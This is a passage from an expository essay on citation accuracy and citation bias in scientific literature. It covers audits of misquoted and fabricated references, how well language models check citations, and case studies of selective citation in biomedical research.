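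The true number is probably much higher. Three reviewers checked a sample of the results and confirmed that 91% of the references the system had flagged were fabricated, but the researchers didn't estimate how many it missed. They also excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. Zhao and colleagues, whose method didn't depend on identifiers, estimated that 0.27% of references in the same archive were non-existent by August 2025, or about one in 370, compared with one in 24,000 in the *Lancet* audit. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the *Lancet* figure is an average over three years.

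Automated audits can also overstate the number of faulty citations. In the first version of a preprint on AI survey papers, İlter reported that 17% of citations led to no digital object. After re-examining the references, İlter found that the result did not hold and corrected it in a later version.

Even by the higher estimate, fabrication is much rarer than misquotation. Baethge and Jergas's 8% for major errors is about 30 times Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for fabrication. An editor who confirms that every reference exists therefore rules out only a small share of common citation errors. The same gap appears in citations written by AI. *OpenBioRQ*, a 2026 test of AI agents on biomedical questions, used two language models to judge whether 4,649 citations to real papers supported the claims. One judged that 11% did not, and the other 16%.

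### Language models as checkers

Checking quotations by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, built a test set from 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Students in the life sciences compared each citation with its source and marked 39% as errors. The definition of error was broad, and more than a third of the errors were citations placed too vaguely to tell what they were meant to support. Without those and the secondary quotations, the rate is 23%.

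GPT-4 recognised 90% of the accurate citations but caught very few of the inaccurate ones. The task wasn't easy for people either, as the students' agreement on whether citations were accurate had a kappa of only 0.31.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu compared two ways of using a model on the same material. They gave it either the whole source or only the five sentences that a search tool ranked as most relevant to the citation. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 69% of the time with both methods, but it caught 113 of 220 errors with the five sentences and 55 with the whole source.

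Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. It was 69% for both methods, so the 58 extra catches must have come with about as many extra false alarms. That accuracy isn't impressive, since a tool that approved every citation in the full test set would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers then ran the five-sentence method on 2,898 other citations, and it flagged 34% of them. The 34% can't be used as an error rate, because the method misses about half of the errors and flags some sound citations.

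Detectors do much better on tidy test data than on citations from real papers. Huang and colleagues tested models on SciFact, a collection of short scientific claims paired with abstracts, and on 222 of the citations from the audit of *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals. They scored each model by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the errors and most of its flags are right. The best score for spotting contradicted claims was 86 out of 100 on SciFact and 29 on the real citations. Before training for the task, one small model tended to approve any claim on the same topic as the abstract.

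Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems do well on planted errors. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers changed some of a paper's citations to point to the wrong source, and a language model caught every one in three separate runs without flagging any of the others. But a citation to the wrong paper is fairly easy to catch. Liu and colleagues included subtler distortions when they tested eight models, several of them from 2026. The models had the most trouble with errors of meaning, such as a claim slightly broader than its source.

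Liu and colleagues' test is also easier than an editor's job in that they gave the model the relevant passage. An editor's tool has to find that passage in a full paper, and Sarol, Ming and colleagues' search method missed almost half of the sentences that the students had marked as relevant. A model can already help an editor find suspicious sentences, but a result that a citation is accurate is weaker evidence.

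### How many citations to check in one document

Audits estimate averages over many articles, while an editor usually wants to know about one. Suppose the editor draws 20 citations at random from a long review and finds no errors. If the review's true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

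An editor who checks 20 citations and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. This is weak assurance because the average rate of major errors is 8%, and a review with that rate would pass 20 checks about 19% of the time.

If $n$ checks find no errors, the upper limit is about $3/n$. The editor needs 59 clean checks to lower it to 5% and 299 to lower it to 1%. Most papers contain fewer than 299 citations.

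Estimating an error rate requires checking more citations than ruling out a high one does. If three of 20 checked citations are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 38%. If 15 of 100 are wrong, it runs from about 9% to 24%. Checking 20 citations can be enough to identify a document with a very high error rate, but not to distinguish a good document from an average one.

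Short documents are easier to audit. If the text has 40 citations and the editor finds no errors in 20 of them, probably no more than four of the 40 (10%) are wrong. The editor could find the exact number by checking the other 20.

These figures assume that the checker catches every error and that the editor samples from the citations in the text. If the tool catches only 51% of errors, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, 20 clean results are compatible with an error rate as high as about 27%. If the editor samples from the reference list instead, a source cited once is as likely to be checked as one cited ten times, and the denominator problem returns.

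### What a perfect score leaves open

Every audit described here starts from a reference list, so none can detect a study that the author left out. Baethge and Jergas state that their review does not cover "the appropriateness or selectivity of citations". They also note that none of the 46 audits reported results on cases where an author should have cited something and didn't.

The usual standard for judging quotations makes this blind spot larger. Jergas and Baethge discuss sentences like "for a long time psychiatrists have debated about x", followed by a few references. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source showing that there has been a long debate. In an earlier audit, Baethge and a colleague accepted it if the cited papers were examples of the debate, and most other auditors appear to have done the same. This standard is sensible for checking whether authors describe their sources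 correctly, but it also accepts "studies show that the drug prevents migraine" with citations to two or three trials in which the drug worked.

An audit can therefore rank a cherry-picked review above a fair one. The migraine review that cites 18 positive studies and two null ones, all described correctly, has an error rate of zero. A fair review of the same research, with 20 citations and the average error rate, would misquote three or four of its sources.

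## Studies comparing what was cited with what had been published

To measure selective citation, a researcher has to list the studies that bear on a claim and then check which of them later papers cite. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease in which muscle fibres degenerate. The claim was that the fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. At least 200 journal articles had presented this claim as likely or established.

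### β amyloid in diseased muscle

Greenberg searched PubMed for English-language papers that might mention β amyloid or its precursors in connection with muscle disease. The search found 766 papers, 242 of which discussed the claim. Greenberg then traced the 675 citations between these papers on this subject.

The most important comparison covers ten papers with experimental data on the claim, of which four supported it and six weakened or refuted it. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from other laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. They reported that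 the precursor of β amyloid also appeared in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease examined, so it was not specific to this one.

The ten papers received 214 citations. The four supportive papers got 94% of them, about 50 each, and the six critical papers got 6%, about two each. All ten had been in print for about 12 years, so the critical papers had not come out too late to be noticed. Other authors cited supportive work from one laboratory but neglected its critical papers, so hostility to that laboratory doesn't explain the gap either. The laboratory itself never again cited one of its own critical papers, though it cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times.

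Very few citations altered what a source had found. Greenberg's diagram of the network marks three, all of them to the same critical paper. Its authors had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and had found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. If an editor had drawn 20 of the 675 citations at random, the chance of drawing at least one of those three would have been

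$$1-\frac{\binom{672}{20}}{\binom{675}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

Greenberg describes another altered citation that the diagram doesn't mark, and including it raises the chance to about 11%. Either way, the editor would probably have found no altered meanings in a literature that hardly ever cited six of the ten relevant experiments.

Greenberg also found other citations that misrepresented their sources. Of 37 citations supporting a related claim, that β amyloid builds up before any other damage appears, nine led to papers that didn't address the order of events. Some authors cited a hypothesis as a fact. One paper stated that deposits of β amyloid precede other changes in the fibres, but its source stated only that they "may represent early changes". Authors also cited conference abstracts 17 times as though they were full papers.

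An editor who randomly spot-checked five of the 37 citations for the related claim would have had a 77% chance of finding at least one that led to an irrelevant paper. Finding one would have been a good reason to distrust the authors' scholarship, but it would not have revealed the six critical papers.

Many of the authors may not have known about those papers. According to Greenberg, no review article mentioned the critical data, and 95% of the chains of citations supporting the claim ran through four reviews by a single research group. Someone who learned the field from these reviews and followed up their references would have found little besides the supportive experiments. The same selective citation then spread to work that depended on the claim. In 17 papers on animal and cell models of the disease, 31 of 32 citations to the experimental papers were to the four supportive ones. Nine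 funded grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained 23 citations to the experimental papers, of which 20 were to supportive data, two misdescribed critical data and one reported it as critical.

A weakness of the study is that Greenberg worked on the same disease and decided which statements counted as supportive or critical, though a colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. The study shows that the published discussion relied on a one-sided part of the evidence, but this doesn't establish whether β amyloid injures muscle.

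### Reviews of diets for heart patients

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, applied Greenberg's method to a smaller body of research, on whether people who already have heart disease benefit from eating less fat or from replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. Leng wanted to know how reviewers had used the available trials before 1984, when an NIH panel advised that diet could help such patients.

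A search of four databases returned 244 records. Leng screened these, checked them against recent systematic reviews and examined 19 trials closely. To qualify, a trial had to assign patients at random, test diet alone, last at least a year and report heart attacks and deaths. Four trials qualified, all published between 1965 and 1968. The Oslo trial found fewer repeat heart attacks in the diet group but no significant difference in overall deaths, and its report recommended the diet. The other three trials found no clear benefit, and their reports concluded against it.

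Leng then used citation indexes to find 62 reviews, published from 1969 to 1984, that cited at least one of the four trials and discussed its results. The table groups the reviews by what they concluded from the trials. Its last column shows how many times the reviews cited the four trials, as a share of the citations they could have made to them.

| Conclusion about the diet | Reviews | Cited only the Oslo trial | Cited all four trials | Share of possible citations |
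|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 23 | 1 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 1 | 6 | 68% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 3 | 2 | 56% |

Most of the supportive reviews (82%) cited only the one favourable trial. They left out the other trials without arguing that they were flawed, so their readers would not have learned that those trials existed. Five of the 17 reviews that didn't support the diet were also one-sided, citing only unfavourable trials.

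There were only four trials, all in print before the first of these reviews appeared, so the usual excuse for an incomplete review, that there was too much to read, doesn't apply. Citation didn't improve over the 16 years. The Oslo trial was the only one with statistically significant results, and its findings appeared in four journals. These advantages had nothing to do with a reviewer's opinions and may partly explain why all 17 neutral reviews cited it, but they don't explain why most neutral reviews also cited other trials while most supportive ones cited only Oslo.

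Leng can't tell whether the reviewers formed their opinions before choosing which trials to cite. A reviewer who favoured the diet may have passed over the unfavourable trials, or one who knew only the Oslo trial may have reasonably concluded that the diet worked. Copying citations from earlier reviews could also produce the pattern, and the effect on a reader is the same in each case.

### Vitamin C and colds

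Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, argued from 1970 onwards that large daily doses of vitamin C prevent colds and make them milder. His critics accuse him of selecting his evidence, and his main defender accuses the critics of misreporting theirs.

Greenhalgh (1997), in *How to read a paper*, uses Pauling to warn doctors about unsystematic reviews. According to Greenhalgh, the Dutch researcher Paul Knipschild had shown that Pauling quoted selectively from the medical literature in his 1986 book, *How to Live Longer and Feel Better*. When Knipschild's group searched the literature systematically, they found one or two trials that strongly suggested vitamin C prevented colds, but far more that showed no benefit.

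Kleijnen, Knipschild and a third colleague (1989) had published a report on that search. They searched an index of medical journals, followed up the references in every article they found, and identified 61 trials. They scored the quality of each trial's methods and concentrated on the best 11. Only one of the 11 found that vitamin C reduced the number of colds, and the reduction was small. But seven found an improvement of roughly 10% or more in the length and severity of colds, while four found none. Greenhalgh's summary mentions only prevention, so its readers wouldn't learn that the search had partly supported Pauling.

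Pauling's main defender is Harri Hemilä, a public health researcher at the University of Helsinki. In *Pauling's meta-analyses (1971a,b)*, Hemilä (2012) argues that Pauling used the trials available at the time. Pauling pooled four placebo-controlled trials in 1971. Nearly all the trials now available came later, largely because Pauling had made the subject popular.

This is a fair defence of the 1971 papers, but Knipschild's charge concerned a book from 1986, when there were many more trials to choose from. Even for 1971, the defence depends on the criteria for including trials. About half of the reports on Kleijnen and colleagues' list date from before 1971, so Pauling's four were a small part of what had been published. Including only placebo-controlled trials of reasonable doses could justify leaving out many of the rest, and Kleijnen and colleagues thought poorly of the early trials'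 methods. Hemilä also concedes that Pauling was "greatly over-optimistic". Pauling had estimated the benefit from a single trial, in which children at a Swiss skiing camp had 45% fewer colds on vitamin C, and then applied that estimate to everyone.

The sceptics relied heavily on a 1975 review by Thomas Chalmers, a leading advocate of randomised trials. Chalmers averaged seven comparisons and found that vitamin C shortened colds by 0.11 days, or less than three hours. He acknowledged some effect on severity but dismissed the benefits as "of questionable validity".

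Hemilä and Herman (1995), in *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, compared Chalmers's figures with the original trial reports. The worst error they found concerned a trial that Chalmers had led. It had four groups:

| Capsules taken every day | Capsules taken during a cold | People | Average length of a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Placebo | 46 | 7.14 days |
| Placebo | Vitamin C | 43 | 6.46 days |
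| Vitamin C | Placebo | 44 | 6.71 days |
| Vitamin C | Vitamin C | 57 | 5.92 days |

Chalmers's review reports a placebo group of 89 people whose colds lasted an average of 6.3 days. That group combines the 46 people who took only placebo with the 43 who took vitamin C during their colds, but 6.3 days is the average for the two groups that took vitamin C every day. Chalmers apparently merged the four groups into two and then swapped their results, which made vitamin C seem to lengthen colds by half a day. The review also gives the average cold length in the skiing-camp trial as 1.35 days with vitamin C and 1.95 without, but the original figures are 1.8 and 2.6.

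Swapping the two results back raises Chalmers's average from 0.11 days to 0.25. Hemilä and Herman's own average is 0.93 days, mostly because of their choice of trials and measurements. They excluded trials that gave less than 1 gram a day, which is sensible for testing Pauling's claim. But they also left out a 1974 trial that gave 1 to 5 grams a day. In that trial, people on vitamin C spent almost exactly as long indoors per cold as one placebo group, and slightly longer than another. Hemilä and Herman argue that the groups seem to have differed from the start. Still, all six results they averaged were statistically significant and favoured vitamin C. Including the 1974 trial would lower their average to about 0.78 days.

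Each side of the vitamin C debate has since accused the other of selecting evidence. Hemilä (2012), in *Problems with statements by vitamin C experts*, complains that the US nutritional recommendations cite only four of about 40 placebo-controlled trials on colds. *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* makes a similar complaint about the British recommendations of 1991, and reports that one of the people behind them had suspected selection bias in a 1997 meta-analysis favourable to the vitamin.

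The two sides' estimates of vitamin C's effect on colds are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Hemilä (1998) agrees with the sceptics that large doses don't reduce the number of colds that ordinary people in Western countries catch, though there may be an exception for people under heavy physical stress. Hemilä and Chalker (2022), in *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, give the results of their 2013 review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews. Taking vitamin C every day shortened colds by 7.7% in adults and 14.2% in children. For an adult with a five-day cold, that is about nine hours. Trials in which people started taking it only after symptoms appeared have found no consistent benefit.

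Hemilä is a party to this dispute, so his own assessment can't settle it. The 1995 paper is dedicated to Pauling, and its other author worked at the Linus Pauling Institute. But the estimate of a small benefit doesn't depend on Hemilä. Knipschild's group, which had no wish to flatter Pauling, estimated about 10%, and an earlier Cochrane review, written in 1998 without Hemilä, estimated a reduction of about 9% in days with symptoms. A new review would have little new evidence to draw on. *Vitamin C reduces the severity of common colds*, a more recent meta-analysis, used ten trial reports, eight of them from 1981 or earlier. Regular vitamin C probably shortens colds slightly. Pauling's claims were far too strong, and so is the statement in a 1993 nutrition textbook, citing Chalmers, that the trials "failed to show an effect".

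### Counting citations to stroke trials

Greenberg and Leng read each paper's statements about its sources. A quicker method is to take a list of comparable studies and count the citations to each.

Misemer, Platts-Mills and Jones (2016), in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*, studied citations of trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots. They took their list of trials from a 2014 Cochrane review and left out small pilot studies and trials that were hard to find or read, such as those not published in English. Eight of the remaining trials tested alteplase (tPA), the only such drug with US approval for stroke. They called a trial positive if patients on the drug did significantly better on the trial's main outcome, neutral if there was no significant difference, and negative if patients on the drug did significantly worse or if safety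 concerns supported stopping early.

| Trial | Year | Patients | Result | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECASS III | 2008 | 821 | Positive | 335 |
| NINDS | 1995 | 624 | Positive | 330 |
| ECASS | 1995 | 620 | Neutral | 106 |
| IST-3 | 2012 | 3,035 | Neutral | 104 |
| ECASS II | 1998 | 800 | Neutral | 102 |
| EPITHET | 2008 | 101 | Neutral | 72 |
| ATLANTIS B | 1999 | 613 | Negative | 51 |
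| ATLANTIS A | 2000 | 142 | Negative | 18 |

The positive trials averaged 333 citations a year, about three and a half times as many as the neutral trials (96) and nearly ten times as many as the negative ones (35). The order was the same among seven trials of other clot-dissolving drugs, but the numbers were smaller.

Eight trials is a small sample, but the ranking is perfect, with both positive trials at the top and both negative ones at the bottom. If results had no bearing on citations, that would happen by chance only once in

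$$\frac{8!}{2!\,4!\,2!} = 420$$

orderings. The labels leave some room for judgement. ATLANTIS B found no difference on its main outcome, and Misemer and colleagues called it negative mainly because more patients on the drug had bleeding in the brain. Moving it to the neutral group would lower the neutral average from 96 to 87, and the positive trials would still be far ahead.

### The average across fields

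Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) pooled research of this kind in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, for which they found 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as articles without them (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported received 2.7 times as many (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence for bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences.

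The larger ratio for authors' conclusions is plausible because readers in a hurry look at an article's conclusion before its p-values. But the two ratios come from different sets of studies, so the gap may partly reflect differences in field and method.

An average bias of this size is mild compared with the worst cases. In the migraine example, 20 of 60 studies were positive. If writers cited each positive study 1.6 times as often as each null one, positive studies would get 44% of the citations, compared with 33% if all studies were cited equally often. At 2.7 times, they would get 57%, still well below the 90% in the cherry-picked review.

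### Innocent reasons for unequal citation

Researchers have good reasons to cite some studies more than others, and a few of these reasons can produce a gap in citations between studies with positive and null results, even if nobody considers the results when choosing what to cite.

A large trial deserves more attention than a small one and is also more likely to detect a real effect. Suppose 15 of the 20 positive migraine studies are large, but only 15 of the 40 null ones are. Writers cite each large study 40 times and each small one ten times, regardless of its result. The positive studies then average 32.5 citations and the null studies 21.25, a ratio of about 1.5. This is close to the average that Duyx and colleagues found, but it arises here without any citation bias. The gap would disappear if large studies were compared only with large ones and small studies only with small ones.

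Reviewers may reasonably ignore badly designed studies, provided they apply the same standard to both sides. Hemilä and Herman accuse Chalmers of failing to do this. Chalmers's table of "reasonably well controlled" trials included two from 1942 in which the researchers knew which treatment each person was getting and had assigned people to treatments alternately. Chalmers put a similar trial that found a significant benefit from vitamin C in a table of weaker studies.

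Older studies have had longer to collect citations, and a review can't cite studies published after it. Comparing citations per year instead of totals only partly corrects for age, because interest in a study rises and falls. The figure for IST-3, for instance, covers less than four years.

These three reasons explain little of the gap between the stroke trials. NINDS and ECASS both appeared in 1995, had almost the same number of patients and got the same top score on a common scale of trial quality, yet NINDS had three times as many citations a year. Across all eight trials, Misemer and colleagues found almost no correlation between size and citations. IST-3, by far the largest, was cited no more often than the other neutral trials.

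It is harder to decide whether to adjust for the journal. Both positive trials appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and none of the other six did. Duyx and colleagues found that a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited, was among the factors most often associated with an article's citations. Misemer and colleagues chose not to adjust for the journal, because a positive result may be what gets a trial into a famous one. If so, results affect citations partly through the journal, and adjusting for it would hide part of the bias. But if editors accepted the trials for other reasons, not adjusting exaggerates the bias, and citation counts alone can't show which is the case.

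Citation counts also don't show why a study was cited. Hemilä and Chalker counted 109 citations to Chalmers's vitamin C trial from 1997 to 2020, compared with 41 to three much larger trials that had found significant benefits. They see this as bias against vitamin C, and for some citations it may be. However, many participants in Chalmers's trial had guessed what they were taking, some by tasting the capsules, and textbooks on clinical trials cite it to show how such guessing can distort results. An author who needs an example of failed blinding has no reason to cite the three larger trials as well. Similarly, some citations to the positive stroke trials may come from papers that mention the standard treatment only in passing and cite the trials that support it.

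### From a field to a single review

Even where the innocent explanations fail, a biased average doesn't show which writers are responsible. Suppose 100 reviews of the migraine research each cite 20 studies. Eighty are fair and cite a third of the positive studies and a third of the null ones. The other 20, like the cherry-picked review, cite 90% of the positive studies and 5% of the null ones. Across all 100 reviews, the average positive study gets about 1.6 times as many citations as the average null one. The same ratio could arise if all 100 writers slightly preferred positive results, so an editor who knows only the ratio can't tell whether a given review is fair or cherry-picked.

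In Leng's data, the 62 reviews cited the Oslo trial, which had favourable results, 57 times and the other three trials an average of 21 times each. These totals suggest that the field strongly preferred favourable results, but nine reviews cited all four trials and five cited only unfavourable ones.

An editor judging a single review has to check that review's own citations, and a pattern will show only if there are enough relevant studies. A reviewer who picked one of the four diet trials at random would pick Oslo a quarter of the time, so a single review that cites only Oslo is weak evidence of bias. No selection from one favourable and three unfavourable trials could give a p-value below 0.25 on Fisher's test. Leng's argument depends on 23 supportive reviews having made the same choice, and it would be unfair to hold that total against any one of them.

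## The independent search and its own errors

Systematic reviewers have spent decades learning how to find the studies that bear on a question, and an editor checking a review's citations can borrow most of their method. Their searches still miss studies, though, and the missing studies may have different results from the ones they find.

### Making a list without using the text's citations

The best-known guidance is the handbook for systematic reviews, now in version 6.5 (Cochrane, 2024), and PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what such reviews should report. Both are meant for people writing a review. The first three steps below follow them, and the other four adapt the same principles to checking someone else's citations.

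1. Write down the claim, and the criteria for a relevant study, before looking at what the text cites.
2. Search several databases, using words that don't depend on what a study found.
3. Screen the results against the criteria and record why each rejected study failed.
4. Draw studies at random from those that remain, or take them all if there are few.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which studies the text cites record what each one found.
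6. Compare how often the text cites studies with different results.
7. If the writer gave a reason for leaving studies out, check whether the cited studies would survive the same rule.

The criteria come first because it is easy to fit them to the studies one already knows. If every trial in a review lasted at least six months, an editor who has read the review may find a six-month minimum natural, and so exclude the shorter trials that the writer ignored. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies*, base the criteria on the participants, the treatment, the comparison and the type of study, and rarely on outcomes. Reviewers may revise the criteria if they find a kind of study they hadn't foreseen, but never because of what the studies found.

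The search terms follow from the criteria. Cochrane's *Searching for studies* describes a typical search as three groups of terms, for the health condition, the treatment and the type of study. A search on the migraine drug would combine words for migraine, names for the drug and words like "randomised" or "placebo". It would not include "prevents" or "effective", because a study that found no effect might not use them. Cochrane requires reviewers to search at least its own register of trials, the index MEDLINE and, if they have access, a second index, Embase. They must also search registers of ongoing and completed trials where relevant, and document the search well enough for someone else to repeat it.

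A writer can't cite a study that hasn't appeared yet, so the editor also needs a cut-off date. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes an early check, published in 1987, of reports of arthritis drug trials. For each report, Gøtzsche took all the trials of the same two drugs that had been in print for more than two years. Gøtzsche classed the selection of citations as positive if the new drug had done well in a larger share of the cited trials than of the available ones. The selection was positive in 44 reports, negative in 22 and neutral in 10. If the authors had no preference, a split as uneven as 44 to 22 would occur less than 1% of the time.

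Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to judge each study independently, and to count studies rather than reports. Page and colleagues note that researchers tend to publish positive studies in more than one article, so counting articles would exaggerate the positive side. Under PRISMA, reviewers should name the studies that nearly qualified and explain why they didn't. The example in EQUATOR Network's *16b. Study selection* is a review of drug-coated balloons for blocked leg arteries, which lists seven excluded trials with reasons such as a comparison with the wrong treatment. If an editor keeps a similar list, the writer can challenge the exclusions.

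Recording results without knowing which studies the review cites matters most when the results are ambiguous. For example, a trial might find fewer migraines but no change in days off work, and a coder who knows that a suspect review cites it may be tempted to call it positive. To prevent this, one person can prepare the list of studies and another, who hasn't seen the review, can record the results.

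Innocent causes of a gap in citation rates can be hard to rule out. Gøtzsche describes a 1995 study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, which found that trials that didn't support the vaccines were twice as likely to be cited as trials that did. This could reflect bias against the vaccines, but a preference for recent trials would have produced the same pattern, because all seven trials in adults published before 1980 had supported the vaccines and six of the seven published later had not. The usual remedy is to compare trials of similar age, but with only one supportive recent trial and no unsupportive old one, this could hardly separate the two explanations.

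### What the citations should represent

Comparing citation rates can reveal that a writer selected studies by their results, but it doesn't settle what a fair selection would look like. The most useful standard is probably to call a cited set representative if someone who knows only those studies, as the text describes them, would reach about the same estimate, with about the same confidence, as someone who had read all the relevant studies.

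The obvious alternative, matching the number of studies for and against, can mislead because a small study can easily miss a real effect. If two studies estimate the same benefit but only the larger one reaches significance, they are counted as one for and one against, although they agree. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this vote counting and describe it as "unacceptable" when the votes depend on statistical significance.

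More studies can make the problem worse. Suppose a drug works, but each study has only a one-in-three chance of a significant result. With three studies, the chance that most of them are significant is 26%. With 15 studies it is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{15-k} \approx 0.09$$

and it keeps falling as studies accumulate. The 20 positive studies out of 60 in the migraine example are what such a drug would produce, whereas a useless drug would produce about three, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If nobody had hidden any studies, the 20 would be good evidence that the drug does something. The cherry-picked review would still be misleading, because its readers would expect an effect large enough for nearly every study to detect.

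If nothing better is available, McKenzie and Brennan accept counting the estimates that favour the treatment instead, whether or not they are significant. If the treatment does nothing, about half of the estimates should favour it. But this count gives a trial of 30 people the same weight as a trial of 3,000, and it doesn't measure the size of the benefit. McKenzie and Brennan prefer a meta-analysis, which can give larger trials more weight and estimate the size of the benefit. An editor with enough data can pool the cited studies, then the full list, and compare the two estimates. Sorting studies by significance is still useful for comparing citation rates, because the writer may have selected studies on that basis.

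A selection with the right proportions of favourable and unfavourable trials can also leave out the most informative one. Gøtzsche discusses trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The largest had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial, but only seven of 44 later reports cited it.

A study's quality is harder to weigh than its size because quality has no agreed unit. An editor can set a minimum standard before reading the results, or work out the conclusion with and without the weaker studies. Either is better than judging the quality of each study after seeing what it found.

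Research on house dust mites shows that how often a trial is cited can have little to do with its size or quality. Gøtzsche and colleagues reviewed trials of chemical and physical methods of reducing mites and found that they didn't help people with asthma. The latest version of the review that Gøtzsche mentions covers 55 randomised trials with 3,121 patients. Most narrative reviews, which follow no systematic search, asserted that several of the methods worked. The trial they cited most had seven patients per group, and its claimed benefit was an error. Of 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical methods, 27 cited too many positive trials relative to the available evidence and one cited too few. Gøtzsche was judging people who disagreed with his own review, but the sizes of the trials don't depend on that judgement.

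Giving both sides equal space is a poor remedy for cherry-picking, because the evidence may be stronger on one side. For example, Gøtzsche cites an analysis that added together, in order of publication, the trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown a significant fall in deaths. By 1988, another 25 trials with 34,542 patients had barely changed the estimate.

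The first eight trials had about 300 patients each, and a single trial of that size often fails to show a difference in deaths. A writer in the 1980s could therefore have cited a few trials with a significant benefit and an equal number without one, described each correctly, and still created a false balance that left readers thinking the question was open. A fair account would have given the pooled result and mentioned the less favourable trials as part of it.

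A dissenting study on a settled question still deserves a mention, in proportion to its weight. But whether the question is settled has to be determined by a search, not by how confident researchers sound. The β amyloid claim looked settled to anyone who followed the citations, although most of the experiments had counted against it.

### Results that the abstract leaves out

Database searches usually cover titles, abstracts and keywords, but not full texts. Authors who test many outcomes tend to put the positive ones in the abstract. The null results may be properly reported in the full text, but these searches will not find them there.

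In *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias*, Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) measured this for research on whether diesel exhaust causes bladder cancer. They searched for studies of diesel and any cancer, then read the full texts. They found 28 articles with results on bladder cancer, but only 12 mentioned the bladder in the title, abstract or keywords. An ordinary search for bladder cancer would have missed the other 16. It would have found three of the 12 only because a database had added "bladder" to its own keywords.

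The 12 findable articles gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.10, meaning 10% more bladder cancer among people exposed to diesel exhaust (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.25). All 28 gave 1.03 (0.96 to 1.11). The change is small, though in the expected direction, and both intervals include 1, the value for no difference. Working backwards from the two intervals gives roughly 1.00 for the 16 hidden articles, and chance could easily explain the gap between that and 1.10. The study shows convincingly that a search can miss most of the articles on a question, but it is weaker evidence that missing them biases the answer.

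The hidden articles, which the ordinary search missed, were also mostly small. They made up 57% of the articles but contained only 19% of the evidence, which Duyx and colleagues measured by the number of cancer cases expected if diesel were harmless.

An editor can reduce the problem by searching for a broader topic and reading more full texts, as Duyx and colleagues did. This takes more time, because most of those texts will be irrelevant.

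Limiting a search to one language can also skew it, though not always in the same direction. Page and colleagues describe a 1997 comparison of trials that the same authors had published in German and in English. The authors were more likely to choose an English-language journal if the result was significant, which suggested that English-only searches would exaggerate benefits. Later studies instead found slightly smaller effects in trials published in English.

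### Following references backwards and forwards

Once reviewers have found some relevant studies, they usually look through those studies' reference lists for more. Cochrane makes this mandatory. But if authors prefer to cite positive studies, the reference lists will lead mostly to positive studies, and the search will have the same bias it was supposed to avoid.

*Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews* (Vassar, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) examined 539 systematic reviews about the ear, nose and throat. The reviewers had searched reference lists for 390 of them (72%). For 228 of those, they had used no other supplementary method, such as checking a trial register. Vassar and colleagues argue that this could push the reviews' conclusions towards significant findings. They couldn't measure whether it did, because none of the reviews identified which studies had come from reference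 lists.

The advice from Vassar and colleagues to move away from reference lists may therefore be premature. They mention a review of complex interventions in which 41% of the included articles came from reference lists and 35% from database searches. Horsley, Dingwall and Sampson (2021), in *Checking reference lists to find additional studies for systematic reviews*, found only weak studies in favour of the practice, but still recommend it where other searches are likely to miss many studies. A better suggestion from Vassar and colleagues is to label the studies that came from reference lists and repeat the analysis without them, so that reviewers know to be suspicious if the answer changes.

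Citation searching can also run forwards, from a known study to the later papers that cite it. This should be less vulnerable to citation bias. A new trial that fails to confirm an old one will normally cite the old one, so a forward search finds the new trial even if no other paper has cited the new trial. In one case study, forward searching found more studies, with less positive results. But reviewers seldom report using it. Briscoe, Bethel and Rogers (2019), in *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*, found that, of 215 reviews, 172 reported checking reference lists and 18 reported a forward search.

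The reference list of the text being checked is the riskiest place for an editor to start searching, because the search may never leave a group of papers that cite one another, as in the β amyloid literature.

### A review of citation bias that missed two studies of it

Reviewers who use several methods can still miss even an obvious paper. The 2017 review by Duyx's team, which pooled 52 studies of citation bias, did not include Gøtzsche's 1987 study of arthritis trials or the 2005 study of dust mite reviews. Both studies had "reference bias", an older name for citation bias, in their titles.

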